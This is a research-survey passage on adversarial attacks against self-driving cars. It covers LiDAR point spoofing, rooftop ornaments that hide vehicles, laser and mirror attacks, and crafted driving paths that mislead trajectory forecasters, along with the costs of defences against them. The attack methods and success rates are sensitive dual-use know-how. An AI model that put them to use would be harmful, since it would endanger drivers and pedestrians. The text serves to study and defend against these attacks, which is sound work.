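A sensor that keeps only the strongest echo records at most one point per beam. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds under the Principle of LiDARs*, built this limit and the fixed beam directions into their attack. They describe each false point by its distance R, horizontal angle α and vertical angle ω:

x = R cos ω cos α, y = R cos ω sin α, z = R sin ω

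The attack picks a beam for each point at random and then changes only R. The gradient it can use is therefore

∂L/∂R = u · ∇L

where L is the attack's loss and u is a vector of length 1 along the beam. Any part of the gradient that points across the beam is lost. If the most damaging direction is at 60 degrees to the beam, only half of the gradient remains.

To hide an object, the attack adds points in the space above it, where they don't block the object's own points. To create a fake one, it fills a box-shaped space 10 m ahead with random points and adjusts their distances until the detector reports an object. In both cases it adds at most about 100 points within 10 degrees. The table gives the success rates on 100 KITTI objects or scenes of each type.

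| Detector | Goal | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Hide | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| SECOND | Hide | 51% | 50% | 51% |
| PointPillars | Create | 22% | 42% | 29% |
| SECOND | Create | 99% | 99% | 18% |

Attacks can still succeed within the beam limits. It is probably easier to make PointPillars miss an object because each of its columns merges the false points above the object with the real points below. Fake cars are hard to create because a real car's points lie on its surface, whereas the attack starts with points scattered throughout a box.

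Yang and colleagues (2022) did not run the same attack without the limits, so it is unknown how much the limits reduced its success. They also assumed that the attacker knows the detector's internals and the car's current scan, which on the road is out of date a tenth of a second later. Their false points were generated in software at exact distances, whereas the laser that Sato and colleagues measured misplaced single points by up to about 10 cm and shifted whole patterns by about 35 cm between scans.

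Adding a camera does not necessarily protect a LiDAR detector. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) applied similar limits to an attack on MVX-Net, which combines image and LiDAR features. The attack left the image unchanged and added points above 100 cars from the KITTI dataset. With 20 added points, the detector missed 39% of the cars, and with 200 it missed 99%. Distant cars were easier to hide because they return fewer points of their own.

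A follow-up, *Adversarial robustness analysis of LiDAR-included models in autonomous driving* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024), extended the work to four models, some of which also use cameras. Models that sort points into voxels were the easiest to fool, and attacks computed on one model transferred well to others. The paper also describes a defence that checks how smoothly the points are arranged. It scored 0.909 at separating attacked data from normal data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

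Sun and colleagues had already argued that the attacker's hardware is the main limit on spoofing. A false point can be metres from any real surface, as long as a laser can put it there.

### Range noise and reflectivity

Moving a point 2 cm farther from the sensor delays its echo by only 0.13 nanoseconds, which the sensor can register only if its range measurements are accurate enough. If their errors have a standard deviation of 2 cm, an untouched point will be off by at least 2 cm about 32% of the time, so a 2 cm shift of one point would be indistinguishable from noise. But if an object pushes 100 points back together and their errors are independent, the error in their average distance has a standard deviation of only 0.2 cm. Noise therefore hides isolated shifts much better than it hides a change in the shape of a whole surface.

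A simulation supports this distinction. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, built a common framework for testing objects on car roofs. They placed several objects in four CARLA driving scenes, such as following a car or having one cut in, and ran the PointPillars detector with and without random noise (standard deviation 0.2, or 20 cm if the unit is metres). The table gives the detector's mean average precision (mAP) over the four scenes, on a scale from 0 to 100.

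| Object on the roof | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 66 |
| Plain sphere | 51 | 36 |
| Shape from Tu and colleagues' method | 48 | 32 |
| Shape from Cheng and colleagues' method | 34 | 21 |

Sensor noise made the attack stronger, but it also improved detection when no adversarial object was present. The detector was trained on real scans, so it may perform poorly on a simulator's unnaturally clean data, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. The result is still evidence against assuming that sensor noise protects a car from adversarial objects.

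Reflectivity is a larger gap in these simulations. A shape affects the scan only if its surface returns enough light, and many detectors also use the strength of each return. Cheng and colleagues set that strength to zero everywhere so that only geometry mattered. They note that return strength differs greatly between sensors, so detectors trained on different datasets may learn different patterns.

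Ignoring the strength of LiDAR returns can change the outcome of a computed attack. In Li and colleagues' simulations of pedestrians, altering return strength alone lowered the average detection rate across six detectors and three scenes from 87% to 72%. A real object's material might therefore make an attack stronger or weaker than its shape suggests.

### Why printed shapes lose their effect

The beams also land in different places as the car moves. If the car's nose dips by one degree under braking, every forward beam lands about 35 cm lower at 20 m, which is three rows on the Waymo sensor. An object that works only when the beams hit certain spots will stop working.

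*AE-Morpher* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2024) attributes the failure of printed adversarial objects mainly to the fact that the optimiser shapes an object by moving its vertices, while real beams mostly hit the faces between them. On a spike with sides that slope at 45 degrees, a beam that misses the tip by 5 cm measures a distance 5 cm too long. On a flat face turned towards the sensor, the same miss barely changes the measured distance. In a simple test, the researchers moved a LiDAR back and forth in front of a figurine and then a box. The figurine's point cloud changed a lot, while the box's hardly changed.

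AE-Morpher replaces the vertices that matter most with flat facets, so that nearby beams measure nearly the same distance and the scans vary less. Expectation over transformation instead searches for a shape that works across many different scans.

To measure the loss, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues used Tu and colleagues' method to make 200 ornaments for each of two detectors. Every ornament hid a car 15 m away in digital tests. The researchers then attached the ornaments to a car in a driving simulator and scanned it with a simulated LiDAR. The table gives the share of ornaments that still hid the car.

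| Detector | Ornament | 10 m | 14 m | 15 m | 16 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Original | 46.5% | 45.5% | 46.0% | 34.5% |
| PointPillars | Rebuilt | 51.5% | 65.0% | 84.0% | 41.0% |
| PointRCNN | Original | 38.5% | 55.0% | 58.0% | 44.5% |
| PointRCNN | Rebuilt | 41.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 50.5% |

More than half of the original ornaments stopped working against PointPillars at the distance they were designed for, even though the sensor was only simulated. Rebuilding the ornaments recovered 38 of the 54 percentage points lost, but they were still very sensitive to distance. Their success rate fell from 84% at 15 m to 41% at 16 m, and a car travelling at 50 km/h covers that metre in 0.07 seconds.

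The results were better in simulated drives with Apollo's version of PointPillars. As the car approached from 20 m to 2 m, the detector missed the car ahead in 70.5% of scans with the original ornaments and 86.2% with the rebuilt ones, a gain of 15.7 points. The paper's headline gain of 38.64 points comes from the shortest approach, which started at 10 m. These drives used only five ornaments, so they are weaker evidence than the test with 200. The rebuilt ornaments were also smaller, covering about two-thirds less area when seen from behind.

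In the physical tests, the researchers moved a 16-beam LiDAR slowly towards a parked car from about 12 m away. PointPillars missed the car in 71.4% of scans at night, and in 80.8% in a daytime test with a different car and larger facets. An ordinary piece of cardboard on the roof didn't hide the car in the night test, so the shape mattered. The researchers did not field-test an original ornament, so they did not measure the benefit of rebuilding it when a real sensor is used.

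The researchers suggest that the real tests went worse than the simulated ones because they couldn't attach the ornaments in the best positions, the surroundings were more complex, and the real sensor had 16 beams instead of 64. Simple processing can also undo much of the attack. When the researchers smoothed the simulated scans, the attack's success rate against PointPillars fell from 84% to 22.5%. But smoothing also made normal detection worse, especially for cyclists, where average precision fell from 81.86 to 62.91.

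### How much does the shape matter?

Cheng and colleagues made an especially useful comparison by testing a plain sphere alongside the optimised shapes. Their attack follows Tu and colleagues' rooftop method but minimises a simpler loss:

L = Σ IoU(b, b*) · s

Here b is a proposed box, b* the car's true box and s the detector's confidence. They define attack success as

(p₀ − p₁) / p₀

where p₀ is the detector's mAP without the object and p₁ its mAP with it. A drop from 80 to 60 therefore counts as 25% success. The researchers optimised the shapes on KITTI and then tested the same shapes on scans from CARLA.

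| Detector | Sphere, KITTI | Optimised shape, KITTI | Sphere, CARLA | Optimised shape, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 15.3% | 35.2% | 48.3% | 56.3% |
| PV-RCNN | 21.5% | 32.0% | 41.2% | 38.7% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.2% | 29.8% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| SECOND | 9.6% | 17.5% | 47.0% | 46.1% |

On KITTI, optimising the object's shape made the attack more effective against all four detectors. On CARLA, an ordinary sphere did as well as the optimised shape, or slightly better, against three of the four. The attack seemed to transfer very well to the new data, but against those three detectors the optimised detail contributed nothing, and anything bulky on the roof had the same effect. A study that tests only its optimised object can easily miss this.

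The researchers also 3D-printed an object, put it on a small car and scanned it with a real LiDAR. They report that the attack worked but give no success rate. This shows that a simulated shape can work on a real sensor, but it is not enough to support their conclusion that simulation is an effective substitute for physical tests.

*DisorientLiDAR* (2025), which attacks a vehicle's estimate of its own position, reports closer agreement between computed and physical results. The attack's effect was highly consistent across KITTI data (64-beam sensor), Autoware (128 beams) and a physical test (16 beams). The paper warns manufacturers not to rely on simulation alone, although its own results suggest simulation predicted the physical outcome well.

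### Motion correction and voxels

Motion correction shifts each slice of the scan to account for the car's own movement. It should move a compact object as a whole and barely change its shape, because the sensor sweeps across the object so quickly. At 60 km/h, the car travels 1.7 m during a scan that lasts a tenth of a second. A car 20 m ahead fills only about 5 of the scan's 360 degrees, so the sensor sweeps across it in 1.4 milliseconds and moves just 2.4 cm in that time. An attacker who uses a laser must still allow for the shift of the whole object to put a phantom in the right place. There is little direct evidence on how motion correction affects attacks, because most studies start from scans that are already corrected.

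Sorting points into cells can remove small shifts. Apollo's older detector divided an area 120 m wide into 512 cells, so each cell was about 23 cm across. A 2 cm shift along one axis of the grid moves a point into a different cell only about 9% of the time. If the point stays in its cell, the cell's greatest height, mean intensity and number of points stay the same.

Chandorkar and colleagues found that newer detectors are, overall, as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as their predecessors. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that shifting points harmed its detector more than adding them, although adding points changed the cloud least. Deleting a few important points could erase an object altogether. But these attacks edited the data directly, so they tested the detector's filtering but not the sensor's.

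### From one scan to a driving decision

Many trackers wait for several detections before they accept a new object. If a detector finds an object in each scan with probability p, and the tracker needs at least m detections in n scans, the chance of acceptance is

P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ (summed over k = m, …, n)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k scans from n. This assumes that detections in different scans are independent. With a rule of three detections in five scans, a phantom that appears in 30% of scans has a 16% chance of acceptance, and one that appears in 90% has a 99% chance.

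The same rule can help an attacker who hides a real object. In AE-Morpher's daytime test, the detector still found the car in 19.2% of scans, which gives the tracker about a 5% chance of accepting it within any five scans. If the tracker had accepted the car before the attack began, it could keep tracking the car through some of the missed scans. Detections also tend to cluster, so these figures are rough.

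Zhang, Luo and colleagues treat an attack as unreliable if it succeeds in less than 90% of scans. By that standard, neither of AE-Morpher's physical tests was reliable enough by itself to mislead a forecaster, although tracking can sometimes make up for the scans in which an attack fails. They also think it is difficult to create a phantom within 5 m of a car that has a modern sensor and a robust detector, and that a moving phantom farther away is more practical.

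The planner can then ignore an error that doesn't affect the route. A phantom object in an empty parking space may change nothing, while the same phantom in the car's lane may cause hard braking. The outcome therefore depends as much on the traffic situation as on the attack, and the attack's success rate against the detector can't predict it. Test suites such as *LiDAR-SHIELD*, which compares detectors and segmentation networks on KITTI and CARLA data, measure only the steps before planning.

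### Digital and physical success side by side

Few studies report the same attack in both settings. The table collects five that allow at least a rough comparison.

| Attack | Digital or simulated success | Success with a real sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Carried objects against PointRCNN (Li and colleagues) | 94.6% in CARLA | 84.6% with a 128-beam sensor |
| Rebuilt ornament against PointPillars (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues) | 86.2% of scans in a simulator | 71.4% and 80.8% of scans |
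| Cone for camera and LiDAR (Cao, Wang and colleagues) | 100% of KITTI scenes | 18 of 20 positions, with a miniature |
| Shadow Hack against PointPillars (Kobayashi and colleagues) | 100% from 11 to 21 m | 98% at 15 m, 0% at 20 m |
| 3D-printed shapes against PointNet (Wen and colleagues) | 100%, because they printed only successful shapes | 11 of 15 |

Most of these attacks lost between 5 and 30 percentage points, which is less than people who distrust simulation might expect. But the sample is biased because researchers choose their most promising attacks for physical tests. Fewer than one in five of Wen and colleagues' shapes had still worked after their surfaces were digitally resampled. Averages can also mislead, as in Shadow Hack, where the real sheet worked almost perfectly at one distance and not at all 5 m farther away.

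Li and colleagues found that their attack became less effective as the number of LiDAR beams increased. Against the detector PDV, its success rate fell from 93.0% with 32 beams to 81.6% with 128. Walking speed and cloud cover made little difference. A result on a cheap sensor with few beams may therefore overstate the danger to a robotaxi with more beams.

### How far each kind of attack has got

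The next table lists the furthest point in the sensing chain at which researchers have shown each kind of attack to work. An attack that was physically tested at one step may not have passed all the later ones.

| Kind of attack | Furthest stage | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Editing points in the data | Detector | Recorded and simulated scans |
| Generating whole scans | Segmentation network | Generated scans |
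| Falsifying the car's motion estimate | Detector | Recorded scans |
| Adding points that obey the beam grid (Yang and colleagues, 2022) | Detector | Recorded scans |
| Mist and smoke | Sensor in a physical test, detector in simulation | Parked car and edited scans |
| Radio interference | Sensor | Physical tests of five LiDARs |
| Rooftop ornament (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues) | Detector | Real LiDAR moving slowly |
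| Carried objects (Li and colleagues) | Detector | Real LiDAR on a stationary car |
| Mirrored sheet on the road | Detector | Real stationary LiDAR |
| Object for camera and LiDAR | Collision in simulation, detector in physical tests | Simulator and real sensors |
| Laser attack on localisation (Nagata and colleagues) | Position estimate | Real streets and indoor spaces |
| Cardboard near a parked car (Lou and colleagues) | Forecast | Field test |
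| Mirror that adds a phantom (Yahia and colleagues) | Driving decision | Real car at 8 km/h |
| Laser that adds or removes points (Sato and colleagues) | Driving decision | Small self-driving vehicle at up to 15 km/h |

The attacks that changed how a real vehicle drove worked without precise changes to the point cloud. A false wall, a missing obstacle and a reflected car are large enough to tolerate centimetres of error and the gaps between beams. The laser tests at 60 km/h likewise removed nearly all of a pedestrian's points. The most precise attacks have mostly been limited to data files and simulators.

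### Attacks outside experiments

Researchers staged every physical test described here. None was an attack on a commercial vehicle in public traffic, so the tests don't show how often such attacks happen, if at all.

Such an attack could be hard to recognise afterwards. When Sato and colleagues drove without a laser, one detector missed a pedestrian within 30 m about half the time, so a crash report that recorded only a missed pedestrian would fit either an attack or an ordinary failure. If the car kept its raw scans, an investigator might notice the random points that some laser attacks leave, but a person carrying a large box would leave no such trace.

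## How can a vehicle's own movements mislead the system that forecasts them?

An attacker can also mislead the forecaster just by driving a slightly altered path near the self-driving car. Unlike in an attack with false LiDAR readings, every measurement is accurate, but the forecaster predicts a lane change or a stop that doesn't happen.

### How 20 centimetres become 2.6 metres

The simplest forecaster assumes that a vehicle will keep its present speed and direction:

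yᵗ = x⁰ + t · (x⁰ − x⁻¹)

Here x⁰ is the vehicle's latest position, x⁻¹ the position before it, and yᵗ the forecast position t steps ahead. If the attacker's latest position is a distance δ to one side of where it would otherwise be, the forecast moves sideways by

(1 + t) · δ

Suppose the positions are 0.5 seconds apart and δ is 0.2 m. The vehicle then seems to be moving sideways at 0.4 m/s. A six-second forecast has 12 steps, so its last position moves by 13 · 0.2, or 2.6 m. If the vehicle was in the middle of a lane 3.7 m wide, the forecast now ends in the next lane.

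Neural forecasters can also use the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, but they rely heavily on recent motion. One of them, FQA, bases its forecasts mainly on the vehicle's last two positions.

### Searching for the worst path

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, presented the first attack on forecasting in self-driving cars that took real-world constraints into account. It starts from a recorded path and shifts each position. The attacker can try to maximise the average error (ADE), the final error (FDE), or the average deviation to the left, right, front or rear:

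D = (1/T) · Σ (yᵗ − sᵗ) · uᵗ (summed over t = 1, …, T)

As before, yᵗ is the forecast position and sᵗ is the true one, while uᵗ is a unit vector in the chosen direction. A deviation to the left can look like a lane change, and one to the rear like braking.

No position may move more than 1 m, which is the space on either side of a 1.7 m wide car in the middle of its lane. The speed, the acceleration and the rate at which the acceleration changes must also stay within three standard deviations of the dataset's average. If a set of shifts Δ breaks a limit, the method multiplies all of them by the largest θ between 0 and 1 that satisfies every limit.

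The white-box version uses projected gradient descent, while the black-box version uses particle swarm optimisation, which repeatedly adjusts ten candidate paths, within the allowed changes, towards the best ones found so far. The black-box version needs only the model's forecasts and worked about as well as the white-box version. A path consists of only a few positions, so the search is much smaller than for an image or a point cloud.

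Zhang and colleagues tested three forecasters on 100 scenes from each of three datasets: Apolloscape (city traffic), NGSIM (motorways) and nuScenes. They also tested a version of the forecaster Trajectron++ that uses a map, which only nuScenes provides. The table shows the average error in metres before and after the white-box attack.

| Forecaster | Apolloscape | NGSIM | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
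| GRIP++ | 1.97 → 7.14 | 7.29 → 9.24 | 5.46 → 8.32 |
| FQA | 2.37 → 5.64 | 5.44 → 7.05 | 5.28 → 7.83 |
| Trajectron++ | 1.31 → 7.11 | 2.31 → 9.64 | 5.31 → 8.73 |
| Trajectron++ with map | – | – | 2.69 → 6.81 |

Across the ten combinations, the attack raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150%. In 62.2% of attacks, the average deviation exceeded 1.85 m, half the width of a lane, which the researchers consider likely to affect the car's driving.

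The increase in error varied widely around the average. The error of Trajectron++ on Apolloscape more than quintupled, while that of GRIP++ on NGSIM, which was already more than 7 m, rose by only 27%. The limits on the attacker's acceleration and braking also varied. On Apolloscape the limit was 9.9 m/s², close to the hardest braking a road car can manage. Loose limits can't fully explain the large increases, though, because the error of Trajectron++ also quadrupled on NGSIM, where the limit was about 1.5 m/s².

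A car makes new forecasts several times a second, so an attacker usually has to mislead many in a row. On Apolloscape, 53.6% of the deviations exceeded half a lane when the attack targeted a single forecast, but only 22% did when it had to work for three seconds. The attacker has to use one path for all the forecasts and so cannot optimise it for each one.

When the largest allowed shift was reduced from 1 m to 0.2 m, the three-second forecasts still deviated sideways by an average of 1.31 m. The constant-velocity forecaster would deviate slightly more, by an average of 1.6 m, if an attacker shifted the last two positions by 0.2 m in opposite directions. Ordinary extrapolation can therefore produce errors of this size without any weakness peculiar to neural networks.

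Paths computed to mislead one forecaster also increased the error of another about 90% of the time. They worked much better on FQA than on Trajectron++, where the resulting errors were only about 16% as large as on the model the paths were computed for.

In one example, a vehicle alongside the self-driving car stayed in its lane, but GRIP++ forecast that it would cross into the car's path. Under Apollo's planning rules, the self-driving car would have had to brake at 12 m/s², more than most cars can achieve. Zhang and colleagues also reproduced a false lane-change forecast in a simulator with the complete Apollo 6.0 software, and Apollo braked.

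### Making the path drivable

Checking positions only every half-second can make an impossible path look harmless. For the same 0.2 m sideways shift, the sideways acceleration calculated from the recorded positions is 0.2/0.5², or 0.8 m/s². But a car that had been driving straight would need at least twice that, 1.6 m/s², to move 0.2 m sideways in half a second.

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, therefore filled in the path between the recorded positions and changed the driver's controls instead of the positions themselves. Their model of a vehicle has two controls, the acceleration a and the curvature κ, which is 1 divided by the radius of the turn. At each small time step Δt, the speed v, heading θ and position (x, y) change as follows:

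v ← v + a · Δt

θ ← θ + v · κ · Δt

x ← x + v · cos θ · Δt, y ← y + v · sin θ · Δt

Each new value is computed from the old values on the right. Every step is differentiable, so the attacker can work backwards from the forecast error to a change in a or κ. Limits on a and κ keep the path drivable, and penalties keep the vehicle within about 1 m of its original path and away from other traffic.

On 150 nuScenes scenes, AdvDO raised the average error of AgentFormer, a forecaster from 2021, from 1.83 to 3.39 m. The earlier method of Zhang and colleagues raised it to 2.34 m, but 10% of its paths turned more sharply than a real car can. With realistic limits, that method raised the error to only 1.88 m.

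A second version of AdvDO kept the vehicle's current position, speed and heading fixed and changed only its earlier movements. The forecasting error then rose only to 2.23 m, so most of AdvDO's effect came from changing the vehicle's state at the moment of the forecast. A vehicle that really has turned slightly towards the next lane gives a forecaster some reason to expect a lane change.

Yin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SA-Attack*, took a different approach. They first searched for a damaging path without enforcing vehicle limits, then simulated a car trying to follow it. The simulated car steers towards a point ahead, and the faster it goes, the farther ahead it looks. The curvature it aims for is

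κ = 2e / d²

where e is the sideways distance to that point and d the distance ahead. Yin and colleagues set d to the distance covered in two seconds, or 2v. The resulting sideways acceleration is v²κ = e/2, so a point 1 m to the side calls for 0.5 m/s² at any speed. This helps explain why the method suits both slow and fast traffic. The car also steers back towards its first real future position, which avoids a sudden jump where the altered path ends.

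Across five combinations of forecaster and dataset, SA-Attack raised ADE by 120% and FDE by 82%. Acceleration along its paths never exceeded 1.8 m/s², whereas about 10% of the paths from the 2022 search method required more than 6 m/s². Both AdvDO and SA-Attack needed full access to the forecaster. Their results are now mainly of historical interest because they were tested on forecasters published between 2019 and 2021, but later attacks still use their methods for keeping a path drivable.

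### Changing the future path as well

Even if a car could physically follow the past path an attacker chooses, that path may be incompatible with the recorded future that researchers compare with the forecast. Suppose an attacker plans to turn left but first steers so far right that the turn becomes impossible. A forecast of no left turn would then be correct, but researchers who compared it with the recorded turn would count it as an error.

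Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) addressed this by changing the past and future controls together. They used 1,024 left turns that 16 people made in a driving simulator, in front of or behind an oncoming self-driving car. Trajectron++ took 1.2 seconds of each turn as input and forecast the next 1.2 seconds. The attack could change the acceleration by at most 2 m/s² and the curvature by at most 0.05 per metre. The table compares attacks designed to maximise the average error.

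| What the attacker changes | Average forecast error | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Past positions, without vehicle limits | 4.045 m | 53.4 m/s² |
| Past positions, with the 2022 search method | 3.073 m | 49.4 m/s² |
| Past controls | 1.030 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Past and future controls | 0.250 m | 0.9 m/s² |

Realistic limits removed most of the effect. An acceleration of 50 m/s² is about five times the acceleration due to gravity, so neither of the attacks on positions could happen on a road. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2022 method because it takes its limits from the dataset, and these recordings include several crashes with extreme accelerations. Still, the last row is the best estimate here of what a real driver could achieve, and an error of 25 cm after such a short time is unlikely to matter much by itself.

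The same study also describes a more dangerous goal, which is to hide a collision. The attacker minimises

L = minₜ ‖sᵗ − pᵗ‖ + (1/T) · Σ ‖ȳᵗ − ȳ₀ᵗ‖

where sᵗ is the attacker's altered future path and pᵗ the self-driving car's path. The first term brings the two vehicles together. In the second, ȳᵗ is the average forecast after the attack and ȳ₀ᵗ the average forecast for the original turn, so minimising it keeps the forecast looking harmless.

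About 72% of the resulting paths led to a collision, but the share of forecasts that predicted one rose only from 1.5% to 1.8%. The attacker's past path moved by at most 5 to 7 cm. Schumann and colleagues chose the moment when the self-driving car could barely stop before the junction, so a wrong forecast left it little or no time to react.

The 72% figure is weaker evidence of a flaw in the forecaster than it seems, because the attacker's past path was almost identical to that of a safe turn and the attacker steered into the car's path only afterwards. No forecaster could reliably distinguish the two cases from the past path alone. The oncoming car also kept to its recorded path without trying to avoid the crash. The attack is closer to deliberate ramming than to a trick, and a car can protect itself only by leaving more room or reacting quickly.

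### Attacking with only yes-or-no answers

*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, March 2026) showed that an attacker needs to know only whether the forecast's error exceeds a chosen threshold, such as an average of 2 m sideways or 3 m along the road. The attacker doesn't need gradients or even the forecast positions.

The search starts from a heavily altered path that already misleads the forecasting system. It then alternates between changing the path while keeping it about equally far from the original and moving it closer to the original. The method keeps a step only if the new path still misleads the system. In one example, the distance from the original path fell from 9.48 to 1.20 m after 24 queries and to 0.29 m after about 2,000.

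In the main tests, each attack could use up to 1,000 queries. It succeeded if the forecast passed the threshold and the path stayed within the limits of SA-Attack's vehicle model.

| Forecaster | nuScenes | Apolloscape |
|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | 81% | 76% |
| Trajectron++ | 78% | 80% |
| Trajectron++ with map | 41% | – |

Adding a map nearly halved the success rate. A map doesn't change when the attacker swerves, so it gives the forecaster evidence that the attacker can't alter. In separate tests aimed at overall accuracy, the attack multiplied the average error by 1.9 to 4.2.

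Li and colleagues consider the method practical because real attackers rarely know a model's internals. It still requires running the forecaster 1,000 times on chosen paths and comparing each forecast with the true future. An attacker could do that with a stolen copy or an open-source model. Following a robotaxi would not work, because the attacker would see only whether the car brakes or swerves, and traffic never repeats exactly.

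An attack developed against one forecaster could avoid that problem if it also works against others. In *EL-Attack*, Bai, Tian and colleagues trained a network to generate paths that mislead a forecaster called VectorNet. The paths pull the forecast towards a point in the lane ahead of the self-driving car, where a vehicle would force the car to respond. In tests on the Argoverse driving dataset, the attack succeeded 89.2% of the time against VectorNet and 87.6% against TNT, another forecaster, but only 41.6% against Traj-LLM, a newer forecaster built on a large language model.

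Bai and colleagues also tested a real vehicle that used Autoware and the TNT forecaster. On a straight road, the forecaster predicted something like a U-turn and the vehicle made an emergency stop. On a curve, the vehicle stopped and could not continue. The attacking vehicles existed only in a simulation connected to the real one. Bai and colleagues describe the four test scenes but don't report how often the attack worked. The test shows that a wrong forecast can stop a real car, but not that a person could drive in a way that causes such a forecast.

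### Could a driver carry out the attack?

No one drove a computed path on a real road in any of these studies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that software could steer the attacking vehicle. This would help with precision, which matters because the forecast magnifies the attacker's errors as well as the intended movement. In the constant-velocity example, a 10 cm error in the latest position moves the end of the forecast by 1.3 m, half the shift the attack was meant to cause. Errors in the victim's measurements have the same effect, and the victim's tracker may smooth out the small movements the attack depends on.

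The attacker must also predict where the victim will be. If the victim accelerates by 1 m/s² more than expected for three seconds, it ends up 4.5 m farther ahead, about one car length. A falsely predicted lane change meant to cut across its path might then pass behind it. Zhang and colleagues tested attackers who had to forecast the surrounding traffic themselves, and the attack kept 95% of its effect. But they measured only the error in the forecast of the attacker's vehicle, which depends mostly on that vehicle's own movements. They did not measure whether the false path still crossed the victim's.

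A larger forecast error doesn't necessarily change the victim's plan, so Cao, Xiao and colleagues also weighted each error by how much it could affect that plan. For AgentFormer with a map, the attack raised the unweighted average error by 85% but the weighted error by only 49%.

They also connected the forecaster to two planners. One followed fixed rules and kept to the middle of the lane, while the other could choose from a wider range of paths. The table shows how many of the 150 attacked scenes ended badly.

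| Outcome | One plan for six seconds | New plan every half-second |
|---|---|---|
| Collision, rule-based planner | 26 | 12 |
| Collision, flexible planner | 10 | 7 |
| Leaving the road, flexible planner | 43 | 23 |

Replanning roughly halved most types of failure, because the car could correct its plan as the other vehicle's true path became clear. Tests that use a single forecast leave out these frequent updates, which make a car harder to mislead. In these simulations, the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not avoid the self-driving car, which probably made some collisions more likely than in real traffic.

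An attacker who only wants a self-driving car to brake can cut in front of it, without computing a path. The main advantage of a computed path is that the attacker can stay in lane and look innocent. In the AdvDO study, five licensed drivers reviewed 50 such paths and, on average, judged only 2.2 of them to break traffic rules. The attack would be hard to prove afterwards, but there is currently little evidence that it would work reliably enough to be worth the effort.

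### What the defences cost

The simplest defence smooths the observed path before the forecaster uses it. Zhang and colleagues replaced each position with the average of itself and its two neighbours:

x̃ⁱ = (xⁱ⁻¹ + xⁱ + xⁱ⁺¹) / 3

If the latest position is left unsmoothed because there is no later one yet, smoothing reduces the error in the constant-velocity example from 2.6 m to 1.8 m. But smoothing also dampens the start of a real lane change, so the forecast responds less to a real danger.

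In tests on Apolloscape, smoothing every path reduced the error under attack by 13% but raised the error in normal traffic by 28%. The researchers then used a detector to smooth only paths whose acceleration varied suspiciously. It caught 88% of the attacks but flagged 27% of normal paths. Training the forecaster on smoothed paths, with random changes added to some of them, worked better, reducing the error under attack by 26% and raising the error in normal traffic by 11%.

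Adversarial training trains the forecaster on attacked paths. Cao, Xiao and colleagues used it to reduce AgentFormer's average error under AdvDO attacks from 3.39 to 2.54 m. In normal traffic, however, the share of forecasts that missed the true path by too much rose from 28.2% to 35.1%.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, reduced that cost. Many forecasters draw several random samples of what might happen, and this randomness obscures the gradients needed to find a strong attack. During training, the researchers therefore attacked the forecaster's most likely internal guess instead of a random sample. For each attack δ, they then trained the forecaster to minimise

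L(x + δ, y) + L(x, y) + β · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖

The first term is the error on the attacked path, and the second is the error on the normal path. The third term, weighted by β, keeps the network's internal summaries f of the two paths similar. They also used a vehicle model to generate realistic paths and added these to the training data.

This training cut AgentFormer's average error from 5.09 to 2.73 m (46%) under attacks that moved positions by up to 0.5 m. The error in normal traffic rose from 1.86 to 1.91 m (about 3%). When a planner used the forecasts under attack, the ordinary forecaster led to ten collisions and the retrained one to none. This was the best trade-off among the defences tested, but it requires retraining, and the tests used the same general kind of attack as the training.

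Randomised smoothing works without retraining. The forecaster runs N times on slightly different versions of the observed path, and the car uses the average:

g(x) = (1/N) · Σ f(x + εᵢ) (summed over i = 1, …, N)

Here each εᵢ is random noise. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues tested this defense in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (March 2026), using 20 forecasts each time and adding the noise to either the vehicle's positions or its controls.

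Averaging doesn't protect the constant-velocity forecaster. The random shifts cancel on average, but the attacker's 0.2 m shift remains and still moves the forecast by 2.6 m. Averaging helps only where a network overreacts to particular small changes. It also adds some noise. If each position has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 m, the end of the averaged six-second forecast still varies by about 1 m.

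The measured benefit was also uneven. The table shows average errors for noise of 0.25 m and attacks that could move positions by up to 1 m. L-GAP is the set of left turns from the driving simulator, rounD covers traffic at German roundabouts, and ADAPT is another forecaster.

| Forecaster and dataset | Noise added to | Error under attack | Error without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT, L-GAP | Controls | 2.952 → 1.428 m | 1.169 → 1.164 m |
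| ADAPT, rounD | Controls | 0.747 → 0.569 m | 0.537 → 0.494 m |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | Positions | 2.057 → 2.020 m | 0.473 → 0.471 m |
| Trajectron++, rounD | Positions | 6.335 → 2.708 m | 0.116 → 0.341 m |

At the roundabouts, the noise defence nearly tripled Trajectron++'s normal error, meaning its error without an attack. Retraining the model with the noise reduced this error only to 0.300 m at best. The other three rows support the conclusion of Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues that accuracy without an attack falls only marginally, if at all. The wrong kind of noise can also make an attack worse. With 1 m of noise derived from the controls and no retraining, a weak attack on Trajectron++ at the roundabouts caused an error of 10.6 m, compared with 5.0 m without the defence.

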